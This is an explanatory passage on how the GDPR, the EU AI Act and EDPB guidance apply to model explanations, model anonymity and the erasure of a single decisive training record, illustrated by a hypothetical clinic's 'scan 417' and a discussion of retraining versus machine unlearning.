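The case depended on two parts of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents or a contract makes the decision necessary. Under these two exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful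 information about the logic involved".

The Court ruled that this information must explain the procedure and principles the company actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and to contest the result. Saying how far a change in the person's own data would have led to a different result may be enough, but giving a complex formula is not. If the company believes an explanation would reveal other people's data or trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

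The ruling doesn't mention training records. An applicant could argue that if her result depended on one stranger's file, an explanation that omits it doesn't describe the principles the lender actually applied. But the Court concentrated on how companies use a person's own data, so it is far from clear that this argument would succeed. A diagnosis that a doctor genuinely reviews would usually fall outside Article 22, because it isn't solely automated.

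The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, which include many used for credit scoring. Article 10 requires their training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of certain significant decisions, including the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed many of the high-risk rules, including Article 10. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, these rules apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices.

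The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies from the general date of 2 August 2026, because it is not among the exceptions in the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But the provisions that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so it is uncertain whether anyone can use the right before then.

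None of these laws requires a company to trace a prediction to particular training records. Article 10 concerns the quality of a dataset, so a mislabelled scan could be evidence of a breach whether or not anyone's diagnosis depended on it. Articles 15 and 86 require explanations that a person can use, and a company could often provide one without knowing which records the prediction depended on. An audit would still help a company show that its data was sound and its explanation accurate.

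#### When a model is anonymous

Privacy law may also apply to the model itself. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded that regulators can't assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous and must assess each case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract training subjects' personal data directly from it or obtain it through queries, intentionally or not. Regulators must consider all the means people are reasonably likely to use. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, these include membership inference.

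A model can use scan 417 to diagnose other patients without revealing anything that identifies the patient who was scanned, so dependence on a single record isn't enough to establish a privacy breach. The regulator would need to know the risk of disclosure for the most exposed patients, which can be high even when the average rate is low.

### Deleting a decisive record

The GDPR also gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their data erased. If the patient in scan 417 uses this right, the clinic can delete the file, but a neural network already trained on the scan will keep diagnosing new patients as before. If the network is anonymous, it contains no personal data to erase. Otherwise, deleting only the file leaves some of the patient's data in the network, and the clinic would struggle to argue that it had fully complied.

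The most reliable way to remove the scan's effect is to retrain without the scan, any copies and other files from the same patient. If the clinic's audit left out all of these files, the clinic already has 50 models trained without them and can switch to one. With a one-neighbour classifier, deleting the stored scan is enough, because the stored examples are the model.

Machine unlearning methods try to achieve the same result with less computation by altering the finished model to behave as if it had never trained on the record. Rare records that decide a prediction are among the hardest to unlearn. In the earlier example of a network with one relevant weight, neither further training on the remaining scans nor a damped influence function would noticeably undo the effect of scan 417. To check an unlearning method, the clinic would have to compare the altered model with models trained without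 the scan, which requires the retraining it hoped to avoid. A membership test can't replace this comparison, because it can miss a record that still affects the model.

Deletion also affects other people. The next patient with the disease may be told they are healthy, and a patient with a related disease may become easier to identify in the training data. These effects don't override the first patient's rights, but the clinic should warn its doctors that the model can no longer recognize the disease, and look for other cases of it to train on.

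If scan 417 has the wrong label and the patient hasn't asked for deletion, correcting the label is better than removing the scan. A model retrained with the right label could recognize the disease in the next patient, but would probably miss it if the scan were removed.
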